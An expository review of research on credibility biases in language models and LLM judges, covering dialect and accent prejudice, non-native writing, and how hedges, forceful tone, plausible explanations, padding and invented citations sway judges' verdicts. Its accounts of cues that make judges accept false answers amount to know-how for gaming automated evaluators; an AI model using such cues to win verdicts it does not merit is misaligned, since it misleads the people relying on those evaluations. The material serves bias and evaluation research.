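3. Record the probability that the model assigns to a particular next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Divide the probability after the AAE tweet by the probability after the standard one, take the logarithm, and average the results over all pairs.

The result is an association score, q, for each word x:

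> q(x) = average of log [ P(x after the AAE text) / P(x after the standard text) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after its partner. That pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average score. A positive average means the model associates the word more strongly with AAE, and zero means dialect makes no difference on average. The prompt never mentions race. Because the score comes from probabilities, it can reveal associations that would not appear in the model's answers to direct questions.

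Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs. They also tested unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different subjects, and the text given to a real hiring system would differ in both ways. They report that the two tests largely agreed, but their main figures combine both, so those figures aren't purely matched-pair results.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, the first in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated AAE most strongly with five words that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three words were also among the five that people in the 1933 study most often chose for Black Americans. When Hofmann and colleagues named the race instead of showing the dialect, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive words. Both models were trained on human feedback, which seems to have removed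 the open prejudice without affecting the associations with dialect.

### Mock jobs and mock trials

To test decisions about speakers, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with occupations. All of the models were less likely to associate AAE writers with a job. The jobs they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, and the ones they associated least included psychologist, professor and economist. How strongly the models associated a job with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in the job's prestige.

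In the mock trials, the prompt described a defendant and gave one of the tweets as the defendant's statement. The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", or of "life" and "death", after correcting for how likely each word was without any tweet.

| Decision | Tweet in AAE | Tweet in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

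The higher conviction rate is not good evidence of disbelief, because the tweets were not testimony. A remark about bad dreams, for example, contains no alibi or denial for a judge to reject. In the sentencing test, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, so credibility could hardly have mattered. The defendants were also fictional and neither guilty nor innocent in fact, so nobody can identify the wrong verdicts or calculate d′ or c.

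Hofmann and colleagues left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. Their experiment is good evidence that dialect influenced these models' decisions about people when the models had nothing else to judge by. It is unknown how much dialect would have mattered alongside fingerprints and witness testimony.

### Naming the dialect

Later research on German found that models can discriminate against a group even when the prompt names it openly, contrary to what the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had suggested. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 passages from dialect editions of Wikipedia, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations.

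Each prompt described two writers. In one version, the model saw a passage by each. In the other, it saw only a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The model then assigned each of ten adjectives to one writer or the other. Half of the adjectives fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and half meant the opposite. Bui and colleagues scored the answers as follows:

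> bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean the opposite) − 1

If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. GPT-5 Mini scored 1 for "uneducated" when given the passages.

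In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of both writers and then recommended, for example, which of them should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. When the prompt named the dialect, Gemma 3 27B gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education in more than 95% of cases. Naming the dialect usually produced a stronger bias than showing it. This was true of 70% of the significant differences in the adjective task and 88% of those in the decision task. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

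These scores may overstate the bias. The model has to pick one writer for every word, so a slight but consistent preference gives the same score as a strong one. When a prompt contains only a dialect label, the model also has nothing else to base its choice on.

Bui and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Hofmann and colleagues, but both results may be right, because Bui and colleagues named a dialect while Hofmann and colleagues named a race. Developers have worked hard to stop models from disparaging racial groups and have probably done much less to protect speakers of Low German.

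The German study's two tasks also gave conflicting results on friendliness. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. In the adjective task, most of the significant results contradicted that view, with models calling the dialect writer unfriendly. In the decision task, the same models treated dialect writers as the friendly ones. Since trait and decision results can conflict within one experiment, neither is a safe guide to whether a model would believe what the speaker says.

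### Comparing two speakers side by side

Many model judges compare two answers in a single prompt, as the MT-Bench grader does. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes dialect bias worse. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B rated each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the two tweets in a pair either separately or together.

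They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′. It is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When they rated tweets separately, all three models favoured standard English on almost every trait, mostly by small or medium amounts. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and under 0.2 for determination. The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both tweets. DeepSeek-V3's gaps increased by 52% on average, and the share of traits with a gap above 0.5 rose from 67% to 91%. Labelling the dialects widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when they compared tweets, but had no consistent effect when they rated tweets separately.

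The effect of comparison may not be general, because it was inconsistent in the other versions of Llama that Kondapally and colleagues tried, at least when the prompt didn't label the dialects. Some of the gaps also may not be biases. The largest were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. Standard English is by convention the more formal variety, so a judge might call it more sophisticated as a comment on style, but that doesn't justify the gap for intelligence.

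All 12 traits concern how a tweet comes across. The experiment didn't test whether a judge comparing answers side by side would also be more likely to call the AAE speaker's answer wrong.

### Second-language writing

Unlike dialect features, a non-native writer's mistakes are real errors in the language the writer is trying to use, but they are still weak evidence of the writer's honesty. Earlier research cited in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) found that spelling and grammar errors made people trust the sender of an email less, although the content was the same.

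Orita and colleagues had people and language models judge emails by learners of Japanese and versions rewritten by native speakers. The emails asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or turned down a request. Each of 1,536 Japanese adults read one email and rated its writer on five-point scales. Six models rated 145 pairs of emails, but never rated the two versions in a pair consecutively. The scales covered fluency, status (intelligent, competent, educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate). The table shows how far the learners' ratings fell below the native writers' ratings, for people and for GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test. The last figure for GPT-5.4 was calculated from its other published results.

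| Raters | Fluency | Status | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.11 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.95 | −0.62 | −0.22 |

The fluency gap is not a bias, because the learners' emails were less fluent. The status gap is harder to justify, and GPT-5.4 was slightly harsher on status than people were. All six models were milder than people on solidarity, where the largest model gap was −0.38.

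Models and people both marked the learners down overall. People did so by about the same amount whatever the learner's first language, while the models' ratings varied with it. Orita and colleagues suggest that models react mainly to details of the text, whereas people react to the writer as an outsider.

The solidarity scale is the closest of the three to credibility because one of its items is "trustworthy". A lecturer who finds a student less trustworthy might doubt the reason given for a late essay. But Orita and colleagues report only the average of the scale's three items, and they did not ask the raters or the models whether they believed the emails.

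### Accents in speech models

Older voice assistants turned speech into text before passing it to a language model, which removed the accent. Newer speech models process the sound itself, so an accent can influence them. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions in six English accents, each with a male and a female voice, and with and without hesitations. They gave the recordings to three speech models and had Gemini 3 Flash rate the 2,880 replies without information about which accent had prompted them.

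Across all three models, accent had no significant effect on how helpful the replies were. But when Gemini compared replies in pairs, those to Eastern European accents won 142 comparisons and lost 192, the worst record of the six accents. Human raters were more sensitive than Gemini and found replies to both Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than replies to a US accent. However, there were only 18 raters, and each combination of accent and gender had a single voice, so the models could have been reacting to something in a recording other than the accent.

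The study measures how well a model serves a speaker, not whether it believes them. A model can give a vague answer to someone it would believe completely, and the speakers in this experiment were asking questions, which are neither true nor false.

### Judges that prefer answers in English

The experiment that comes closest to testing judgments of truth compared languages rather than dialects. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. They kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each question and asked a model to pick the better one. In the tests most relevant to bias, one answer was in English and the other was in another language, such as Swahili. The researchers instructed the model to ignore the language. The right answer was in English in half of these tests,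 so an answer's language gave no clue to whether it was right.

Zhou and colleagues measured the judge's lean by comparing its accuracy in the two cases:

> preference for English = (accuracy when the right answer is in English) − (accuracy when the right answer is in the other language)

A judge might be right 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and 60% of the time when it isn't. Its average accuracy across the two cases is 75%, which reflects its ability, and the 30-point gap reflects its preference for English. Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction between sensitivity (d′) and bias (c).

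Most of the seven judges, which included GPT-5.1, preferred English answers when the question was in English, whether or not they were correct. When the question was in the other language, the judges disagreed. Aya Expanse, which was built for multilingual use, still preferred English for nearly every language, while M-Prometheus, which was trained as a multilingual judge, tended to prefer answers in the language of the question. Part of the bias toward English may therefore be a preference for answers in the same language as the question.

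This is a credibility bias, since an irrelevant feature changed which answer the judges accepted as correct. But it's weak evidence about dialect, because a judge may understand Yoruba poorly. Two of the models were close to guessing in Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language. A dialect of English is much closer to the text these models mostly learned from.

### Whether unfamiliar wording explains the bias

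One hypothesis is that credibility biases arise because models give lower credibility ratings to wording that was rare in their training text. Researchers can test this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model and is low for familiar phrasing.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the difference in perplexity between two answers predicted how strongly a judge preferred one of them. For M-Prometheus, the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. Adding the language of the answers improved the predictions a lot for Yoruba but only slightly for Chinese. They conclude that perplexity can't fully explain the bias. They acknowledge that they may have underestimated its role, because the perplexity of a short answer is hard to measure. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style first,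 and any errors in that step would make perplexity seem less important than it is.

The dialect studies also suggest that unfamiliarity does not cause the prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE better but had stronger negative associations with it. If unfamiliarity were the cause, those models should have been less prejudiced against AAE.

In another test, Bui and colleagues corrupted about half the words in standard German passages with typos, deletions and random substitutions. On every trait except friendliness, the models showed a stronger bias against real dialect than against the corrupted text. Hofmann and colleagues likewise report that neither noise in the text nor a general bias against dialects explained their results. They also tested Appalachian and Indian English, and according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American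 English, study finds*, the biases were similar to those against AAE but less severe.

Models judged a person less educated even when the prompt only stated that the person writes in Bavarian. This is probably the best evidence against the hypothesis that unfamiliar wording causes the bias, because such a prompt contains none. The models must have learned the association from what people write about dialect speakers. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole cause, but it may add to the bias, especially in languages that a model barely knows.

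### Whether dialect changes truth verdicts

None of these experiments gave a model the same claim, alibi or testimony in two dialects and asked whether it was true. The nearest equivalent for dialect asked whether statements were toxic. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and produced versions in 60 language varieties, mostly with translation software and programs that imitate dialects. Three small models, now dated, then rated these versions. Accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on the standard variety by an average of about 1.5 points for two of the models and 8 points for the third.

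Those small gaps in accuracy don't rule out larger differences in individual verdicts, which Faisal and colleagues did not compare. A model that flagged more harmless statements in dialect but also caught more toxic ones could have the same accuracy in both varieties. The models also agreed with the human ratings only about half of the time, so many verdicts could change without affecting overall accuracy.

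The findings on traits and decisions make a bias in truth verdicts plausible but don't establish it. A model that associates AAE with ignorance might well give less weight to what an AAE speaker claims. But King's students thought the AAE speaker more likely to be in a gang and no less credible, and Kuyucu's listeners believed the speakers they considered less competent. A model can also often check a claim against what it already knows. If someone writes in AAE that Paris is the capital of France, the dialect may make no difference. It could matter more when the claim is an alibi that nobody can check.

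In a direct test, fluent speakers of AAE would reword a mixture of true and false claims, including some that the model can't verify, without changing the content. A higher c for the AAE versions would be a credibility bias, while a lower d′ would more likely mean that the model had trouble understanding the dialect. Adding random typos to a copy of each standard English claim would show whether the model was reacting to AAE in particular or to any departure from standard spelling and grammar.

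## Matched-pair tests of confidence, fluency and length

Confidence and length are easier to change than dialect, since anyone can delete "I think" from a false claim or stretch a weak answer to three paragraphs. Researchers have also tested how confidence and length affect truth verdicts much more directly than they have tested dialect. In many of these experiments, the judge has to say which answer is correct, so a change in its verdicts reflects a change in the answers' credibility.

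### Confidence and fluency in people

People tend to believe speakers who sound sure of themselves, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) gave participants forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident.

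Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message, and messages that are easy to take in seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true slightly more often.

A model that had copied the confidence heuristic would trust confident answers more than plain ones, and plain answers more than hedged ones. Fluency is harder to carry over to models, because a system that receives only text cannot detect the colour of the letters. The nearest equivalents are familiar wording and a smooth explanation attached to an answer. Familiar wording explained only part of the preference for English answers that Zhou and colleagues measured.

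### How judges treated doubt in 2024

The fullest test of confidence is still EMBER, the benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, though all five of its judges are now out of date. It tests the 20 strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) and 20 weakeners (phrases that express doubt) that language models used most often. GPT-4 wrote half of its 2,000 answers to factual questions, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote the other half. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

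| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, confident | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
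| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers when GPT-4 stated them plainly, but only 73.7% of the same answers with a hedge. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even though it had the reference answer.

Hedging moved GPT-4o's criterion from −0.27 to 0.29, turning a slight lean toward accepting answers into a slight lean toward rejecting them. Its d′ also fell, from 2.37 to 1.84. On the Bing chatbot's answers, the criterion moved about half as far, from −0.11 to 0.16, and d′ barely changed. The shift toward rejecting answers is therefore the more dependable result, and hedges may or may not also make a judge worse at recognizing correct answers.

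GPT-4-turbo was the exception. It accepted slightly more answers when they contained a hedge, whether they were right or wrong.

EMBER's other half has 823 items, each with an instruction, a correct output and an incorrect one. The judge had to pick the correct output without a reference answer. The researchers combined plain, confident and hedged versions of the two outputs in all nine ways and showed each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Four of the nine combinations show the pattern:

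| Correct output | Incorrect output | Llama-3-8B accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | hedged | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| plain | plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| hedged | confident | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| hedged | plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |

When the correct output contained a hedge, the judges did slightly better against a confident error than against a plain one. Across both halves of EMBER, most judges ranked plain answers above confident ones and confident answers above hedged ones. The low ranking of hedged answers fits the confidence heuristic, but the heuristic predicts that confident answers would rank above plain ones.

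One possible reason for the second penalty is that the confident phrases could sound odd. For example, one benchmark sentence is "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Human annotators checked that the markers fitted naturally, but a judge may still treat such a sentence as clumsy.

The researchers also gave 100 of the question-answering items to nine people. Three saw the plain answers, three the confident ones and three the hedged ones, all with the reference answer. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. These figures would clearly show a penalty for hedging as large as GPT-4o's, but might not show one as small as Llama-3-70B's. They also combine right and wrong answers, so if people rejected more of both, the effects on accuracy would largely cancel out.

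When people and models both had the answer key, the models penalized doubt but people didn't, so the models can't have been copying how people behave in that situation. They may instead have applied a habit that makes sense only without an answer key, when a hedge is one of the few clues available.

The penalty for expressing uncertainty was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. A company that chose between the models this way would pick the worse one because the better one's answers expressed uncertainty. In training, the same penalty could teach a model not to express its uncertainty. Rewording the judge's prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it.

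### Confident errors and judges from 2026

No published study seems to have rerun EMBER on judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest later test is in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They had a Llama model reword answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, making the wrong answers assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the right ones tentative ("It is possible that..."). Each judge then chose between the two answers to each of 500 questions.

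Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. So the wording misled Claude on at most five questions, and the other two on fewer than 40 each. Some of those errors probably had other causes, but we can't tell how many because Yin and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on the original wording.

These figures suggest that strong judges now penalize expressions of doubt only slightly, at least when an answer is easy to check. But TruthfulQA has been online since 2021, so the judges may have learned its answers well enough in training to ignore the wording. The test also didn't measure how often a judge rejects a correct but hedged answer shown alone, as EMBER's first half did. A judge can prefer a hedged answer in a comparison and still reject it when it's shown alone.

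### Whether confidence is a valid cue

A judge without an answer key has reason to distrust hedged answers only if they are wrong more often than unhedged ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues measured this for five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one missing a key detail, such as the chief's name in a question about a chief's tribe. Nobody asked the models how sure they were, so any hedging was unprompted.

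Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is evidence of error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

Sadi and colleagues summarized the cue's validity with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The wording of these models' answers scored 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. On the questions with a detail missing, where the models had to guess, 27.3% of the wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% on the complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

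The study provides little evidence on whether emphatic wording is a sign of accuracy, because the models rarely used it. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers contained words such as "definitely". How well such wording predicts accuracy will also differ between models and could change with each new version.

Hedges are much more useful when they appear on false statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the messages that were wrong, and the share of those messages that raters accepted fell from 59% to 34%. When the paper instead used a measure of the model's uncertainty to place the hedges, some appeared on correct messages. Ratings of how likely those messages were to be correct fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100, while ratings of hedged errors fell only from 61.5 to 51.9.

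Stated confidence can also fail as a cue because every speaker claims to be highly confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates between ten since-replaced models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Since one side has to lose, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to about 100%. The models gave themselves an average chance of 72.9% before seeing the other side's arguments, and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt stated that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%.

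Confidence can help a judge separate good arguments from bad ones only if it varies, so it is no help when both debaters claim an 80% chance of winning. Human debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. But their estimates varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8.

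This evidence is only indirectly relevant to truth. The debates were about policy questions with no correct answer to check, and the models estimated whether they would win rather than whether they were right. The estimates were also private, so a judge reading the speeches would not have seen them.

### Forceful false answers

A false answer can persuade without any phrase such as "I am certain". In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in a neutral tone. A second copy argued for a false answer as forcefully and emotionally as it could, without expressing doubt. A third copy read both, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Both sides had the same word limit, set between 30 and 300.

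The simplest measure of the result is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer, which they call the persuasion override rate. They also introduced a confidence-weighted version, CW-POR, which counts an error more heavily when the judge is sure of it:

> CW-POR = (sum of the judge's confidence over its wrong choices) / (sum of its confidence over all choices)

If a judge picks the false answer to two of ten questions, its plain override rate is 20%. If its confidence is 0.9 on those two questions and 0.5 on the other eight, its CW-POR is 1.8 divided by 5.8, or 31%. Confidence is calculated by multiplying the judge's own rating by the probability it assigns to its choice, so a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

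The five models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and are now dated. All of them sometimes chose the forceful falsehood with high confidence. For most of them, CW-POR was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, Mistral 7B made more confident errors as the answers grew longer, while Phi-4 14B stayed fairly steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little information and very long ones too much rhetoric, but they didn't test this explanation.

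Most of the models were also more easily misled on ordinary questions than on the TruthfulQA questions written to trick a model. A forceful tone may be more effective when a question doesn't look like a trick, but question difficulty could also explain the difference.

The experiment does not show how much the forceful tone contributed, because the false answer was always forceful and the true one always neutral. It had no condition measuring how often these judges chose the false answer when both were neutral. A small model that has learned a popular misconception would choose it in any tone. A matched-pair version would write each answer in both styles, as EMBER did with its markers.

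### Plausible explanations

Language models often explain their answers, and an explanation can make a wrong answer look well founded. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using judges that can read images. Each judge received an image such as a chart or a medical scan, a question about it and a proposed answer. The researchers kept all three fixed and varied only the explanation. The main test used 96 wrong answers, 84 correct ones and 14 judges from five model families.

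GPT-5.4 mini wrote three kinds of explanation: an ordinary justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had produced the answer, and a deliberately persuasive argument that used one of 41 rhetorical techniques. The table shows averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
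| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

When shown an explanation, the judges accepted more wrong answers and more correct ones. Their average criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, meaning they were more willing to say "correct", and 12 of the 14 judges moved in that direction. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (average d′) rose by less than 0.1, which is within the range of chance.

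This barely showed in the judges' accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because their gains on correct answers nearly offset their losses on wrong ones. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, even became more accurate although it caught fewer errors.

Unlike the other cues in this section, an explanation can contain real evidence, so a sensible judge might well accept more correct answers after reading one. But evidence that helps a judge should raise d′, and on average these explanations didn't. They made most of the judges more likely to believe an answer, whether or not it was correct.

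To make the judges more lenient, an explanation also had to fit the answer. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had no relevant content made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Three language models, two of which were also judges, rated how persuasive the arguments sounded, and these ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Threats led the judges to accept about as many wrong answers as dense information did.

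These results are the closest parallel in models to the fluency effect in people, though the mechanism may be different. Ease of reading alone can produce the effect in people, while smooth text helped an answer with these judges only if it also supported that answer.

Difficulty reading the images also does not fully explain the effect, which was smaller but still present on questions the judges could answer. The researchers added 70 questions that the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of those wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive argument.

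The low rejection rates in the main test need careful interpretation because the wrong answers were natural mistakes by GPT-5.4 mini, and other models may find the same mistakes convincing. GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 17.7% of them even without an explanation.

### Length and padding

Early model judges strongly preferred long answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) cite earlier work showing that this preference was stronger than people's. They tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 to see whether the preference persists.

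Lukassen and colleagues tested padding on 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clear and one confusing. GPT-4-Turbo lengthened one answer with redundant phrases, and the judge was told to choose the better answer and ignore length. The researchers padded each answer in turn because most earlier tests had padded only the worse one, which can reveal a bias toward padding but not a bias against it. They also added invented citations to each answer in turn, using pairs of answers to 150 everyday questions. The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer.

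| Judge | Padding: none | Padding on worse | Padding on better | Citation: none | Citation on worse | Citation on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86% | 72% | 95% | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 74% | 87% | 35% |
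| Median of five 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% | 67% | 89% | 31% |

Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it more often. The 2026 judges also reacted to length, but in the opposite direction. They avoided the padded answer, and the better answer lost about 12 points when it was padded.

Marking down an answer for redundant phrases isn't clearly a credibility bias. Both answers were correct, and the prompt covered helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. The lower score violates the instruction to ignore length, but it is a reasonable assessment of the writing, because redundant phrases do make an answer worse.

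Yin and colleagues also tested whether judges picked the correct solution to maths problems from pairs designed to expose a preference for length. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 94.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, but Gemma 4 26B only 76.4%. Some current models may therefore still prefer long answers, though the study again gives no figure for unaltered pairs.

Judges might also favor padded answers more often in some languages than in others. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took good answers in four languages and made worse versions by repeating some of their sentences. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated judge, preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%), 7 of 40 in both Arabic and Swahili (17.5%), and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25.0%). But each set of 40 came from only ten original answers, each tested with two amounts of padding in two orders, so the differences could be due to chance.

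The same judge was also inconsistent in Swahili. Across all the kinds of damaged answer that KC tested, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of the Swahili pairs, compared with 63% of the English pairs. This much inconsistency makes it hard to measure how a judge reacts to any one cue.

### Formatting and invented references

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both model and human judges. The models it tested are long out of date.

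Formatting now seems to matter less. Yin and colleagues added typeset equations and labelled steps to wrong solutions to maths problems, and left the right solutions in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. A judge that can do the maths has little need to rely on layout, so formatting might still matter on questions the judge can't work out.

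The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other on references. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding a fake citation to either answer made judges less likely to choose that answer. When the better answer had the fake citation, the median 2026 judge chose it 31% of the time, down from 67%. GPT-4o already behaved this way, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with fake citations.

Yin and colleagues instead found that invented authority made false answers more persuasive. They added made-up studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to false answers from TruthfulQA but not to the true ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the true answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is no better than chance. Claude made almost no errors on answers from the same benchmark when only their confidence varied, so the embellishments probably caused most of its 106 errors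 in this test.

The form of the reference may explain the difference. Lukassen and colleagues attached a book title, a web address or a quotation to a finished answer, sometimes one that didn't need a source. One of their example questions was how far the AI system is from Paris, and a citation in the answer would look absurd. Yin and colleagues included the authority in the claim itself, with phrases such as "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT", which reads like an argument.

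At least some of the errors may also have come from the judge rewarding relevance instead of truth. When Yin and colleagues had Claude review its own verdicts, it typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still defended its choice by saying that the answer was relevant to the question. A prompt asking only about truth might prevent such errors.

A judge that distrusts an answer with a fake citation isn't necessarily biased, since somebody who invents a source is likely to be unreliable in other ways. But adding the citation didn't make the underlying answer any worse, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges also mark down honest referencing.

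### Which effects shrink with stronger judges

Some verdicts change by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original pair to the judge twice and subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition. The table shows the remaining changes per 100 verdicts. For broken reasoning, where the verdict ought to change, the table instead shows how often it stayed the same.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
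|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Nonsensical reasoning before a correct result | 35 | 1 | 2–10 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

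Judge models now show almost no sensitivity to the order of answers and almost never reward padding, but their reactions to tone have not weakened. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the median 2026 judge chose it 30% of the time instead of 97%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and nobody has had people judge the same pairs. Neither answer was false, so the test shows that the models prefer calm prose, but not necessarily that they judge emotional writers to be wrong.

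The change from rewards to penalties affects who can exploit a judge. Anyone with a weak answer can take advantage of a judge that rewards padding by adding some. When a judge penalizes padding instead, cheats can leave it out, so the penalty falls on honest writers who are wordy or upset. A penalty for hedging likewise puts careful speakers at a disadvantage, while liars can easily avoid it.

Hedging tends to affect stronger judges less, but not consistently. In EMBER's paired test, a hedge on the correct output lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 30.2 points and GPT-4o's by only 5.0. But when the judges marked single answers, the supposedly stronger GPT-4o was far more sensitive to hedges than GPT-4-turbo.

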